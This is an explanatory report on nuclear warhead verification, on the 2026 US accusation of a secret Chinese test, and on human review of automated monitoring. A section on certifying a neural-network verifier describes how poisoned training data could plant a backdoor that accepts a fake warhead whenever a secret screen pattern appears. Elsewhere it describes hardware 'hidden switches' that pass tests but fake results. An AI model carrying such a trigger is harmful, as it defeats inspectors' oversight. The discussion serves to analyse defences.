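An analyst who doubts a seismic program can check the recording, but an inspector usually can't see a nuclear warhead's detailed measurements, because those that would identify it could also reveal how to build one. The owner has military secrets to protect, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. The inspector therefore has to rely on equipment that hides most of the evidence, and the owner has to trust the same equipment near a warhead.

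Arms control treaties have so far avoided this problem by counting missiles and bombers. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* (Yan and Glaser) explains that inspectors counted warheads only indirectly, through the vehicles that carried them. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, did not limit stored, tactical or retired warheads. A treaty that did would probably need a way to check individual warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state. The evidence on how well the methods work comes from laboratories, exercises and simulations.

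### Three questions and two lights

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how the agency could monitor plutonium removed from weapons programmes. Their solution was an information barrier, a device that measures an object but displays only whether it passes. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions it had to answer:

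1. Is there plutonium in the container?
2. Is it weapons-grade?
3. Is there more of it than an agreed amount?

The first two questions are answered by measuring gamma rays, and the mass is calculated from the pattern in which neutrons arrive. The prototype was a large closed box that showed a green light for yes and a red one for no. It shut down if anyone opened it during a secret measurement.

A green light is useful only if both sides trust the equipment that produces it. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) names each side's check. In certification, the warhead's owner makes sure that the equipment reveals no secrets. In authentication, the inspector makes sure that it works as specified and that nobody has rigged it.

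The two checks interfere with each other. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) points out that the owner may want to examine the equipment in private, which is also an excellent opportunity to tamper with it. Once a device has measured a warhead, it may still contain secret data, so the inspector can't take it home to examine it. According to Mayhew, if the IAEA had supplied the equipment, the United States or Russia could have rejected it without giving a reason or even returning it.

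Testing the device on known samples doesn't solve the problem either. Tolk, who worked at Sandia, warned of "hidden switches", which let equipment work correctly in tests but give false results in real use. A device with a chip that turned the light green on receiving a certain radio signal would pass every ordinary test. His remedies included buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary would not know which ones to alter, and taking apart randomly chosen devices. Above all, he wanted the equipment to be simple enough to inspect. Geelhood (2001) had already recommended hardware without unnecessary functions and software with little or no operating system.

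The three parties to the Trilateral Initiative agreed to design, build and test the equipment together. But in 2002 the American and Russian governments declared the study complete, mainly, Mayhew thinks, because they had lost the political will to continue. Scientists from the two countries kept working on the equipment until 2010, and their demonstration of it satisfied Russian security officials. This is good evidence that an information barrier can meet a nuclear power's demand for secrecy, but weaker evidence that an inspector would accept one, because the IAEA never authenticated the equipment for itself.

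### Britain and Norway build one together

Norway has no nuclear weapons, so when it began working with Britain on warhead verification in 2007, Britain could not share any weapons secrets. In exercises in 2008 and 2009, Norway played a nuclear power and Britain sent the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt-60 standing in for the warhead. The teams used a prototype information barrier in the second exercise, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*.

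In 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited a British weapons site for a third exercise, described in Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The hosts would not discuss how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on it, or whether the hosts could fool the detector. Even a perfect information barrier would not have solved this, because the inspectors knew too little about the object and the building around it.

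Norway and the United Kingdom also built a barrier that tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed value. They used standard electronic parts and tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012. They wrote the software in two languages to find out which version was easier to check. One version was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily but another program must translate for the machine. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to the instructions the machine runs. After these tests, they still called the device a research tool and expected difficulties in using it on real inspections.

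Their report distinguishes trust from confidence. Two states may trust each other very little and still be confident that each would detect the other's cheating. Verification has to provide that confidence whatever the level of trust, which is a strong reason to prefer equipment that each side can check for itself.

### Hiding the secret before anyone measures it

An information barrier collects secret data and then conceals them. A zero-knowledge protocol, an idea from cryptography, is a way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The usual illustration is a ring-shaped cave with a locked door at the back. A woman who claims to know the password walks in by the left or the right passage, out of sight. A man outside then calls out the passage she must return by. If she knows the password, she can always obey. If she doesn't, she succeeds only when she happens to have chosen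 that passage, so her chance is one half. The chance of passing ten rounds by luck is:

(½)¹⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,024, or about 1 in 1,000

In 2014 the American researchers Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the idea to warheads. They proposed bubble detectors, tubes in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles, so the measurement needs no electronics. The owner first loads the detectors with the reverse of the image that a real warhead would produce. A neutron beam then passes through the object and adds its image. If the two match, every detector ends up with about the same count, which reveals nothing about the design. The inspector decides at the last moment which object goes with which set of detectors, so an owner who has prepared one set for a real warhead and another for a fake has at most an even chance of getting the right pairing.

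In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia reviewed the proposal. They liked the last-minute choice but found that a failed test would reveal part of the secret image, and that a slight misalignment could make a real warhead fail. Their most serious objection was that the method shows only that objects are alike, so a set of empty containers would also match. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead known to be real, perhaps one taken from a randomly chosen missile, and somebody has to guard it between inspections.

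### The Chinese neural network

Scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy wanted to do without the reference warhead, which can leak secrets and helps only with warheads of the same design. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, propose to replace it with a neural network. The measurement has four steps:

1. A neutron source splits uranium-235 atoms in the object, which release faster neutrons.
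2. These neutrons pass through a polyethylene screen 10 centimetres thick with 400 holes. The owner plugs 60 per cent of the holes in a secret pattern, which scatters the neutrons and blurs the shape of the object.
3. An array of 1,024 bubble detectors counts the neutrons that get through.
4. The network takes the counts and gives 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake.

The training examples came from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer follows many imaginary neutrons along random paths. One of the simulated warheads was a simplified design that American and Soviet researchers published in 1990, with 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 96.3 per cent. The team kept its other designs secret. One fake had uranium enriched to only 49 per cent, and another was missing 4 kilograms of the uranium. Both produced clearly fewer neutrons than the real design.

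Lyu and colleagues did not test the scheme on real components, and they report neither the number of training examples nor an error rate. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025), a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, mentions millions of simulated components and "extremely high accuracy", but Lyu and colleagues' paper contains no figures to support either claim. The article also lists three hurdles: training and testing the system with sensitive data, convincing China's military that the system won't leak secrets, and persuading other countries to accept it. The article describes the first as cleared, which seems premature because the work was only a simulation. Kowitt and colleagues cite the Chinese work as a sign of international interest but do not assess it.

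The network also accepts loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. Lyu and colleagues intended this, and regard it as a sign that the network does not rely on the secret design. But an owner could hand over 12 kilograms of loose uranium, receive a pass and keep the warhead. The scheme would be better at confirming an amount of weapons material than at counting warheads. The Trilateral Initiative's three questions had the same limitation. The Chinese scheme measures only uranium, so it would need new simulations and probably a different measurement for plutonium weapons.

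### What repeated rounds would prove

Lyu and colleagues use the cave to explain why repeating the test catches cheats, and calculate that a cheat would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing all 16 rounds. Real measurements also go wrong by accident, so the last column of this table assumes that a real warhead has a 5 per cent chance of failing each round.

| Rounds | Chance that a cheat passes all of them, at one half each | Chance that a real warhead fails at least once |
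|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 56% |

If one failure were enough for an accusation, ten rounds would catch almost every cheat, but 40 per cent of honest owners would also be accused. The parties could allow a failure or two, but they would then need more rounds to be equally sure. Marleau and colleagues thought each measurement in the American proposal might take tens of minutes to hours, and that it was unrealistic to make many more than tens of measurements per object.

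It is also doubtful whether the one half applies to the Chinese scheme. In the cave, the one half comes from the man's unpredictable choice. In the Chinese scheme, the inspector chooses numbered rods and detectors at random, which helps guard against rigged parts, but the owner decides the pattern of the screen. A fake's chance of passing each round depends on how often the network mistakes it for a warhead. Suppose a cheat hides an extra neutron source in low-enriched uranium, and the network mistakes this fake for a warhead 90 per cent of the time. The fake would pass ten rounds about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the network made the same mistake with every pattern, repetition would not help.

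More rounds might weaken secrecy, because someone who averaged the counts from many different screens might be able to cancel out the random patterns and recover the object's shape. Lyu and colleagues show that a single screen hides the warhead's round outline, but they do not test what a series of screens reveals.

### Certifying a program that nobody can read

Either side can recalculate a plutonium ratio and compare it with a threshold, but neither can check a neural network's rule this way. Secrecy makes this a bigger problem than it was for seismic software, because an inspector who doubts the network's answer can't examine the warhead instead.

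A hidden switch could also be in the network's weights, where checking the program's code would not reveal it. Someone who influenced the training examples could teach the network to accept a fake whenever the screen had one particular pattern. The owner builds the screen, so a dishonest owner could use that pattern during the inspection. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to plug 240 of the 400 holes, so random testing would almost certainly miss the pattern.

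Training the network is a problem for the owner too, because examples based on real designs would expose those designs to the inspectors who help with the training. The finished network might also retain traces of the designs, as one trained on safeguards footage might. Using only public designs would avoid these leaks, but the network might then perform badly on real warheads.

Lyu and colleagues propose that both sides run the simulations and train the network together, then seal the program before the inspection. An intact seal shows that nobody has changed the program since, but someone could have rigged it before it was sealed. Each side could reduce that risk by training its own network and comparing the results.

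The best argument for the scheme is that the screen, not the computer, is supposed to protect the secret. If the counts behind the screen do not reveal it, inspectors can analyse them on their own computers with any program, and no one has to certify a computer at the weapons site. The inspectors might not need a neural network either. The fakes in the paper produced fewer neutrons, so comparing the total count with a threshold might identify them just as well. Lyu and colleagues do not report how the two methods compare.

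Other researchers have gone back to simpler machines because modern chips contain millions of parts too small for X-ray images to show. The talk *Hardware Security at the Limit* proposes a detector built around the 6502, a decades-old processor, with punched cards to store the secret data. The processor's designers did not know it might be used on warheads, so they are unlikely to have built in a back door for that purpose.

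Kowitt and colleagues removed the processor. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, all large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons in two agreed time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that arrive in the first window, and uranium absorbs few of those in the second. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference of about six times the measurement uncertainty.

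Unlike the Chinese team, Kowitt and colleagues measured real uranium, though in flat sheets rather than warhead parts. They have not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on a fake with the wrong shape. The method still needs a reference warhead, and changing what it measures means adjusting or rebuilding the hardware.

To guard against rigged copies, they suggest that the inspectors supply *n* copies of the equipment and the owner take apart all but two. They put the chance of missing a malicious substitution at 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies. But that is the chance that two rigged copies both survive. The inspectors may need only a single leak, and if they rigged just one of the ten copies, it would be among the surviving two 20 per cent of the time.

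## 2014 to 2026: how national agencies and governments treat machine evidence

Scientists design the tools that detect nuclear tests, but governments pay for most of them and decide how to act on the results. The United States has invested heavily in these tools, and in February 2026 it accused China of a secret nuclear test. Its public evidence was a seismic recording so weak that people might expect better software to settle the matter.

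### From the laboratory to the analyst's desk

The National Academies' interim review of the American effort, *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), found that officials often treat the nuclear fuel cycle, test explosions and arms control as separate missions. Scientists tend to specialise by technique. A scientist who models winds can help both to monitor tests and to search for undeclared plants, but may have to deal with different officials for each.

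The government's research plan for 2020 to 2024 listed priorities for all the agencies involved. The National Academies thought the plan was less useful as a guide because it did not rank the priorities or record which ones were already being worked on.

The largest funder is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that is responsible for nuclear weapons. The table shows some of its spending on monitoring and verification, in millions of dollars.

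| Area | 2017 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection from space | 132.3 | 170.3 | +29% |
| Field tests | 61.0 | 91.3 | +50% |
| Near-field and remote sensing, data science | 33.7 | 38.0 | +13% |
| Detection from the ground | 12.0 | 9.7 | −19% |
| All monitoring and verification | 438.0 | 543.1 | +24% |

Within the third category, NNSA increased funding for data science by about 50 per cent, despite any doubts officials had about machine analysis. But it funded a smaller share of the proposals it received for research on arms control technology than in other fields, so researchers there didn't have enough money to pursue their ideas.

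Detection from space costs so much because NNSA takes the research through to finished satellite sensors, which it delivers to a waiting customer, the Air Force. NNSA also developed a monitor that inspectors needed, which continuously measures uranium enrichment inside a plant. The monitor had a field trial at an enrichment plant in the Netherlands and then went into use under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

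After a laboratory publishes good results for a detection algorithm, somebody still has to connect it to a national agency's other software, test it on the agency's own data, train the analysts and update the model as stations change. If no one's budget covers those jobs, the agency may never use the algorithm. Secrecy makes this worse, since a university researcher may not know which events the agency finds hardest or how many false alarms it will tolerate.

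In the United States, the obvious customer for seismic software is AFTAC, the Air Force centre that runs the national monitoring network. In 2020, Heck described an American system that still grouped detections with a version of Global Association, the rule-based program that the International Data Centre (IDC) has decided to replace. American laboratories have since tested how newer algorithms work together. But much of AFTAC's work is secret, so published research doesn't reliably show which tools its analysts use every day, and these could be much more or much less advanced than the IDC's.

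Other national centres have taken part in the research. Scientists at Israel's data centre helped design a program that scores events on the IDC's automatic list, and Geoscience Australia reviewed NET-VISA, the IDC's machine-learning program. Neither example proves that a government relies on such software when it judges a suspicious event.

### What officials have said about AI

American enthusiasm for machine analysis dates back to at least 2014. *The Promise and Prejudice of Big Data in Intelligence Community* (Jani, 2016) quotes a White House report from that year that praised data scientists in Afghanistan for combining satellite and surveillance data to map traffic, which made roadside bombs easier to find.

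Jani himself was more cautious. He argued that programs find correlations without explaining them, and that an opponent who knows which patterns a program looks for can fake them. He wanted experts in the subject to direct the analysis. His point about faking applies directly to a state that hides a nuclear test. But this is one writer's reasoning, and we can't infer from it what intelligence officers think.

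At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) on 13 May, Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, testified that the nuclear weapons enterprise had used AI since 2017 and that NNSA would spend about $600 million on it that year. That is more than NNSA's whole monitoring and verification budget in 2020. Williams mentioned detecting nuclear materials and designing weapons among the uses, but did not say how much would go to each. He worried mainly about keeping up with industry, which now spends far more on AI than the government can.

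Energy Secretary Chris Wright called AI "a massive expansion of human capabilities" and warned that complacency could cost the United States its lead. Neither man expressed distrust of AI, but a senator had just asked them how they were using it and what would help them move faster, so they had little reason to bring up its weaknesses.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told Chernenko that AI was already a huge help to its analysts. He is responsible for modernising the organisation, so one would expect him to be positive.

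None of these statements shows what an official would do if an algorithm reported a nuclear test and the analysts disagreed. A government might pay for a tool but be unwilling to accuse another country on the basis of the tool's output. Interviews or surveys that put such a case to officials would be much better evidence than these statements or opinion essays.

### The accusation against China

The argument over secret tests began before the United States presented any evidence. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A day later he said in a television interview that Russia and China were both testing but "they don't talk about it" (Science News, *If another country tested nuclear weapons, here's how we'd know*). Wright soon played down the announcement. In May 2026 he said that the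 United States did not need explosive tests, although he and Williams acknowledged that the president could still order one (Salem 2026, *Wright*).

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States, which has never ratified it. But it completed the last of its 32 monitoring facilities that December, and all of them still send data to Vienna. Floyd told Chernenko that he feared a domino effect if any major nuclear power resumed testing.

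On 6 February 2026, shortly after the New START treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to NPR (2026), he also accused China of preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" and of using decoupling to muffle its explosions.

The same day, the CTBTO replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

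On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He put the event at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The main recording came from Makanchi in Kazakhstan, a station in the CTBTO's network. *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* reports that Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion".

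The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that its network had detected two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart, in the area Yeaw had referred to. They were far below the level of a 500-tonne explosion, and Floyd said that "with this data alone" nobody could assess their cause with confidence. This is compatible with the CTBTO's first statement, because a real signal can be too weak to identify.

China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies". JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) quotes another reply calling them "entirely without basis". China also urged the United States to renew its commitment to the moratorium on testing. In these replies, China rejected the accusation as a whole without offering another explanation for the signals, and accused Washington of looking for an excuse to test.

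No other government had confirmed the allegation when PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* examined it in February. In October, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, still described it as unconfirmed in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

### Two faint signals, 12 seconds apart

The second signal could have come from a collapsing cavity, as one apparently did after North Korea's September 2017 test. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, argues that a cavity also collapsed at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, within 12 seconds. But small earthquakes can also come in pairs.

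A blast and the collapse of its cavity should also occur in the same place. The coordinates that the CTBTO published for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, but locations based on such weak signals can easily be wrong by tens of kilometres. Because the CTBTO's statement gave no margin of error, the distance neither supports the collapse theory nor refutes it.

The estimated size of the supposed explosion depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. The first two estimates in the table come from applying the yield formulas for two old test sites to a magnitude of 2.75. They are rough, because the formulas are based on much larger explosions. The other estimates are those SWP reports.

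| Assumption | Yield, in tons of TNT |
|---|---|
| Rock like Semipalatinsk, no cavity | about 5 |
| Rock like Nevada, no cavity | about 36 |
| US State Department's estimate, no cavity | 10 |
| The same estimate, if a cavity weakened the signal 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 |

SWP treats the estimate of 200 to 400 tons as a strong sign of a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. But that estimate depends on the assumption that somebody set off a bomb in a cavity, so it can't also be evidence that they did. Without that assumption the estimate is 10 tons, which is less than the 16.3 tons of chemical explosives that American researchers set off in Nevada in 2023.

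SWP accepts that the evidence is inconclusive, but thinks the accusation is more credible because China has not explained the signals. The lack of an explanation is also weak evidence. A guilty government would probably deny everything, but an innocent one might too if it saw the accusation as a pretext.

### What outside analysts found

Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change, which is weak evidence against a test. They pointed out that China could have used another part of the site, and that a test in a tunnel might leave nothing visible from above.

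They also found a magnitude 4.1 event in the US Geological Survey's records for that day, but it was about 200 kilometres from the site and happened at 10:38 GMT (6:38 in the evening local time), 80 minutes after the time that Yeaw later gave. The IDC's reviewed bulletin has an event at the same minute, so this was almost certainly the same earthquake or blast and had nothing to do with the accusation.

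Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the treaty network's recordings from 21 to 23 June using waveform cross-correlation, which is more sensitive than looking for jumps in the signal. A computer slides the recording of an earlier event along the new data and looks for a stretch with the same shape. This can reveal a signal weaker than the surrounding noise, and Kitov writes that it can lower the detection threshold about tenfold.

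Using 76 earlier events as templates, the method found 30 events in the region over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. The IDC's bulletin contained only the one at 10:38. Kitov suspected from the timing that most of the 30 came from mining and other industry. No analyst had reviewed them, and Kitov did not know what time of day the Americans meant. His paper does not list the times of the 12 events, so it doesn't show whether his method found anything at 09:18.

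Kitov's results do show that the ordinary bulletin misses a lot of activity. He estimates that in this part of Asia it is complete only down to about magnitude 4. Smaller events are more common, and at the usual ratio there should be about 18 times as many above magnitude 2.75 as above magnitude 4. A faint signal near Lop Nur is therefore less remarkable than it may seem.

Cross-correlation might miss a secret test in a new place. At stations within a region, a template may match only events within several kilometres of the original event.

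According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, the Norwegian institute NORSAR examined the signals and found that the ratio of the waves fitted an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from one station. This is the best independent support for the American claim. It would be much stronger if several stations had recorded the same ratio, since noise at one station can distort a small S-wave. SWP writes that national monitoring stations also recorded the event, but does not name them.

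### What a better algorithm could have changed

By late February 2026 the signals had already been found, and the dispute was about their cause. A program trained to identify the cause would have had very little to learn from. A column by RCTWG (2026), a tsunami education group in California, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996. The weakest produced waves about 140 times larger than those of a magnitude 2.75 event. RCTWG also guessed, perhaps correctly, that AI was one reason the 2020 event had come up again as a possible test.

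A larger event near Lop Nur on 27 February 2022 was much easier to judge. Stations recorded a shock of magnitude 4.8, about 110 times stronger than the 2020 signal. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared it with older recordings from central Asia and found that it resembled earthquakes in the region more than it resembled past nuclear tests. They had clear signals and suitable examples of both earthquakes and nuclear tests, while analysts of the 2020 event had neither, and no program could have recovered information missing from the 2020 recordings.

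Suppose, as an illustration, that a new program produced a finding 20 times as likely if the event was an explosion as if it was an earthquake. How convincing people found this would depend on what they believed beforehand.

| Who is judging | Probability of an explosion before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst who already suspects a test | 50% | 95% |
| An analyst who thinks an explosion unlikely | 5% | 51% |
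| A government that distrusts the accuser | 1% | 17% |

All three have used the same evidence correctly but still disagree. In practice they would also argue about the figure of 20, because nobody could check it against small explosions at Lop Nur.

Even if they all accepted that it was an explosion, the seismic waves could not show whether it was nuclear. Confirming that would take radioactive gas or debris, and the public American case rested on seismic readings. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the government had other intelligence. It may have had some, and there are good reasons to protect secret sources, but other governments can't weigh evidence they haven't seen.

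Better software would have been more useful in June 2020. If it had flagged the signals within hours, analysts could have searched other stations' recordings and looked for radioactive xenon while some was still detectable. By the time DiNanno spoke, more than five and a half years later, any xenon-133 from the event had halved about 400 times.

A worldwide search down to magnitude 2.75 would have to handle nearly 450 events a day, about 18 times as many as a search down to magnitude 4, and most of them would be harmless. If only Makanchi recorded the events clearly, better software alone could not have put them in the IDC's reviewed bulletin, because the IDC's rules require more than one station.

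### An explosion in Nevada and a rehearsal in Namibia

Governments are now running experiments to try to fill some of these gaps. KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* reports that the underground chemical explosion NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September took place in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site, and that the researchers added radioactive tracers to the explosives. They measured the explosion with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and instruments that sampled gases and radioactive material, according to Thanh Niên's *Mỹ thử nghiệm nổ ngầm dưới lòng đất với mục đích gì?*

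The explosion is part of a series of seven experiments that includes the 16.3-ton blast of 2023. Los Alamos National Laboratory had scheduled two more explosions, for 2026 and 2027, and expects the size and shape of the underground chamber to affect the signals. By comparing the explosions, researchers can measure how a cavity affects each kind of signal in much the same rock. The tracers may show how gas escapes from a muffled explosion.

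Detection algorithms lack examples like these, but there will be only a few, all from one tunnel. The 2023 explosion was larger than the 10 tons that the State Department estimates for a magnitude 2.75 event in China, yet it produced a magnitude of only 1.7. Differences in the rock and the chamber could explain much of this gap, so an algorithm adjusted to Nevada might not work well for Lop Nur.

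Williams presented the experiment as a warning. "You cannot evade American innovation," he said, according to KTNV. A better algorithm could help deter tests even if its results never convinced a foreign government, because a state that expects the United States to notice a muffled test may decide not to carry one out.

If the treaty were in force, the CTBTO could send inspectors to look for evidence of a suspected test. Floyd described an inspection to Chernenko as the last resort, after states had tried to resolve their doubts by talking to each other. In the exercise in Namibia in autumn 2026, an international group invented a suspected test and planted physical evidence for the inspectors to find. Participants, including Russian experts, played the inspectors, the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection. The inspectors also practised keeping a secure record of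 who had handled each piece of evidence, in case the inspected state later disputed it.

Inspectors would also have needed a better estimate of the location. The two sets of coordinates that the CTBTO published for June 2020 are too far apart to fit into one compact search area of the size the treaty allows, which would be about 36 kilometres across. A more accurate program, or an analyst with recordings from more stations, could have helped substantially.

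China and the United States are among the nine states that must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. The United States had based its public case on data from a CTBTO station, but SWP reports that by August it had not yet paid its 2026 contribution to the CTBTO.

Countries could take some measures now. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites, and Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the United States, Russia and China visit one another's sites. The Biden administration invited observers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. If China invited observers to Lop Nur, that would support its denial more than another foreign ministry statement would, though a visit now might reveal little about a small explosion in 2020.

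Visitors would also need to know which explosions the treaty bans. According to Kimball, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that the treaty contains no agreed definition and that the line between allowed and banned experiments is hard to draw in practice. If the United States insists on testing, they would consider allowing very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. That would give inspectors a measurable limit, but it would permit explosions that the treaty now forbids.

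## The case for keeping humans in the loop, and what experiments show about it

In almost all the monitoring described so far, a person makes the final decision. Analysts at the International Data Centre (IDC) examine every event before it enters the reviewed bulletin, the IAEA's 2025 workshop ruled out letting AI recommend safeguards conclusions, and governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The four main arguments for this approach all depend on reviewers actually checking a program's output, and researchers have tested how well people do that.

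### Recognising a case the program has never seen

1. A program often fails on cases unlike its training examples.
2. A secret nuclear test or diversion may well be such a case.
3. People can recognise an unfamiliar case by reasoning about it.
4. A person should therefore examine the evidence.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said in the trade magazine Lab Manager that "machine learning systems tend to fail when they encounter novelty." Developers of verification software can do little about this because they have few recordings of nuclear tests and almost no footage of diversions of nuclear material.

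People have a mixed record with unfamiliar cases. After the Kara Sea event of 1997, Norwegian seismologists examining the data by eye found an aftershock that the automatic system had missed. But in 1961, seismologists estimated that the shallow Gnome explosion was so deep that it would have passed for an earthquake.

The Norwegians also knew that they were studying an important event. In routine work, nobody tells an analyst which of the day's 90 or so events deserves a closer look. People often overlook things that seldom appear, as Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, and nuclear tests are among the rarest events in the IDC's data. The argument is therefore convincing for events that already stand out, but much less so for the thousands that look ordinary.

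### Having someone to answer for an accusation

1. An accusation of cheating can do serious harm, so someone must answer for it.
2. Nobody can hold a program responsible.
3. A person must therefore make the accusation.

Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, asked who would be responsible for a miscalculation in nuclear command: the developer, the commander, the government or the algorithm (reported in Deen, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making*). The need for someone to be responsible is a good reason to have a named official make any accusation, but not much of a reason to have people recheck every step. An official can answer for a program's result just as the head of a laboratory answers for an instrument's.

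The danger is that the machine makes the decision and the official's signature hides this. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. People were in charge of the weapons, but Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes their oversight as "nominal rather than substantive". He blames training and organisational culture more than the individual crews.

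Accountability can make people check more carefully. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, both when the automation was wrong and when it failed to report something. Following a procedure did not give the same protection, and teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation hadn't flagged. This is a warning for the IDC, where senior analysts check the first-line analysts' work and each group might assume the other has looked.

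But accountability could also lead an analyst who fears blame to reject good advice from a program, because their own judgement is easier to defend.

### Giving states a finding they can question

1. States are more likely to accept a finding if they can question it.
2. They can ask a person for reasons, but not a program.
3. A person should therefore review the finding and explain it.

History supports the claim about acceptance. In 1958, Western experts refused to rely on Soviet-run stations because they could not check that the wiring was correct.

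People may not be easier to question than programs. American and Soviet seismologists questioned one another at length in 1959 and still left with different formulas. A sceptical government can rerun a program on the same data, changing one input at a time to see how the result changes, which it can't do with an analyst. Access to the data and a repeatable method is probably more useful to that government than a conversation.

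An analyst's explanation is most useful when it identifies something another state can check, such as the point in a recording where a P-wave begins. If the analyst only repeats the program's score, human review adds nothing that the other state can question.

### Catching different mistakes

1. A person and a program make different mistakes.
2. Each can therefore catch some of the other's.
3. Together they will miss less than either would alone.

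Imagine that a program misses 10 per cent of the relevant images and a person working alone misses 26 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same image only 2.6 per cent of the time:

0.10 × 0.26 = 0.026

Of the four arguments, this one has the best evidence from nuclear monitoring itself. The IDC's analysts and its machine-learning program, NET-VISA, together found 148 of the 292 independently confirmed events from 2013, while the program alone found 135.

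But the analysts had compiled that bulletin without seeing NET-VISA's list. A reviewer who starts from a program's output may search less carefully where the program found nothing, and the reviewer's errors would then depend on the program's. Researchers can measure the size of this effect by giving people an aid and controlling when it is wrong.

### Searching for a T among the Ls

Matzen, Gastelum and their colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories studied how software errors affect people's judgement. They used a standard laboratory task that requires no knowledge of nuclear technology. Participants looked at cloudy grey images, each with ten letter-like shapes, and decided whether one of the shapes was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other shapes had off-centre crossbars and looked a little like an L. Each person saw 120 images, 72 of which contained a T.

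A blue box marked the shape that a program had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers actually placed the boxes themselves to control the errors, and they told participants that the boxes might sometimes be wrong.

In the first experiment, 37 people searched without boxes. In the second, 208 people had boxes that were right between 50 and 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the results without an aid and at three levels of accuracy.

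| Accuracy of the aid | Correct answers overall | Correct when the aid marked a wrong shape and there was no T | Correct when there was a T but no box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | | 74% |
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

The aid helped overall. Even boxes that were right only half the time raised accuracy from 80 to 87 per cent. But when the aid missed a T, people were less likely to find it than those who had no aid, and this drop was most noticeable when the aid was usually right.

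With a 90 per cent accurate aid, people found only 52 per cent of the Ts that it left unmarked. If the person in the calculation above misses 48 per cent of what the program misses, instead of 26 per cent, the share that both miss rises from 2.6 to 4.8 per cent. The 52 per cent figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way, because each of the 35 or so people in that group saw only four such images. The comparison may also understate the harm done by the aid, because the researchers required a record of high-quality online work only of the people given the aid.

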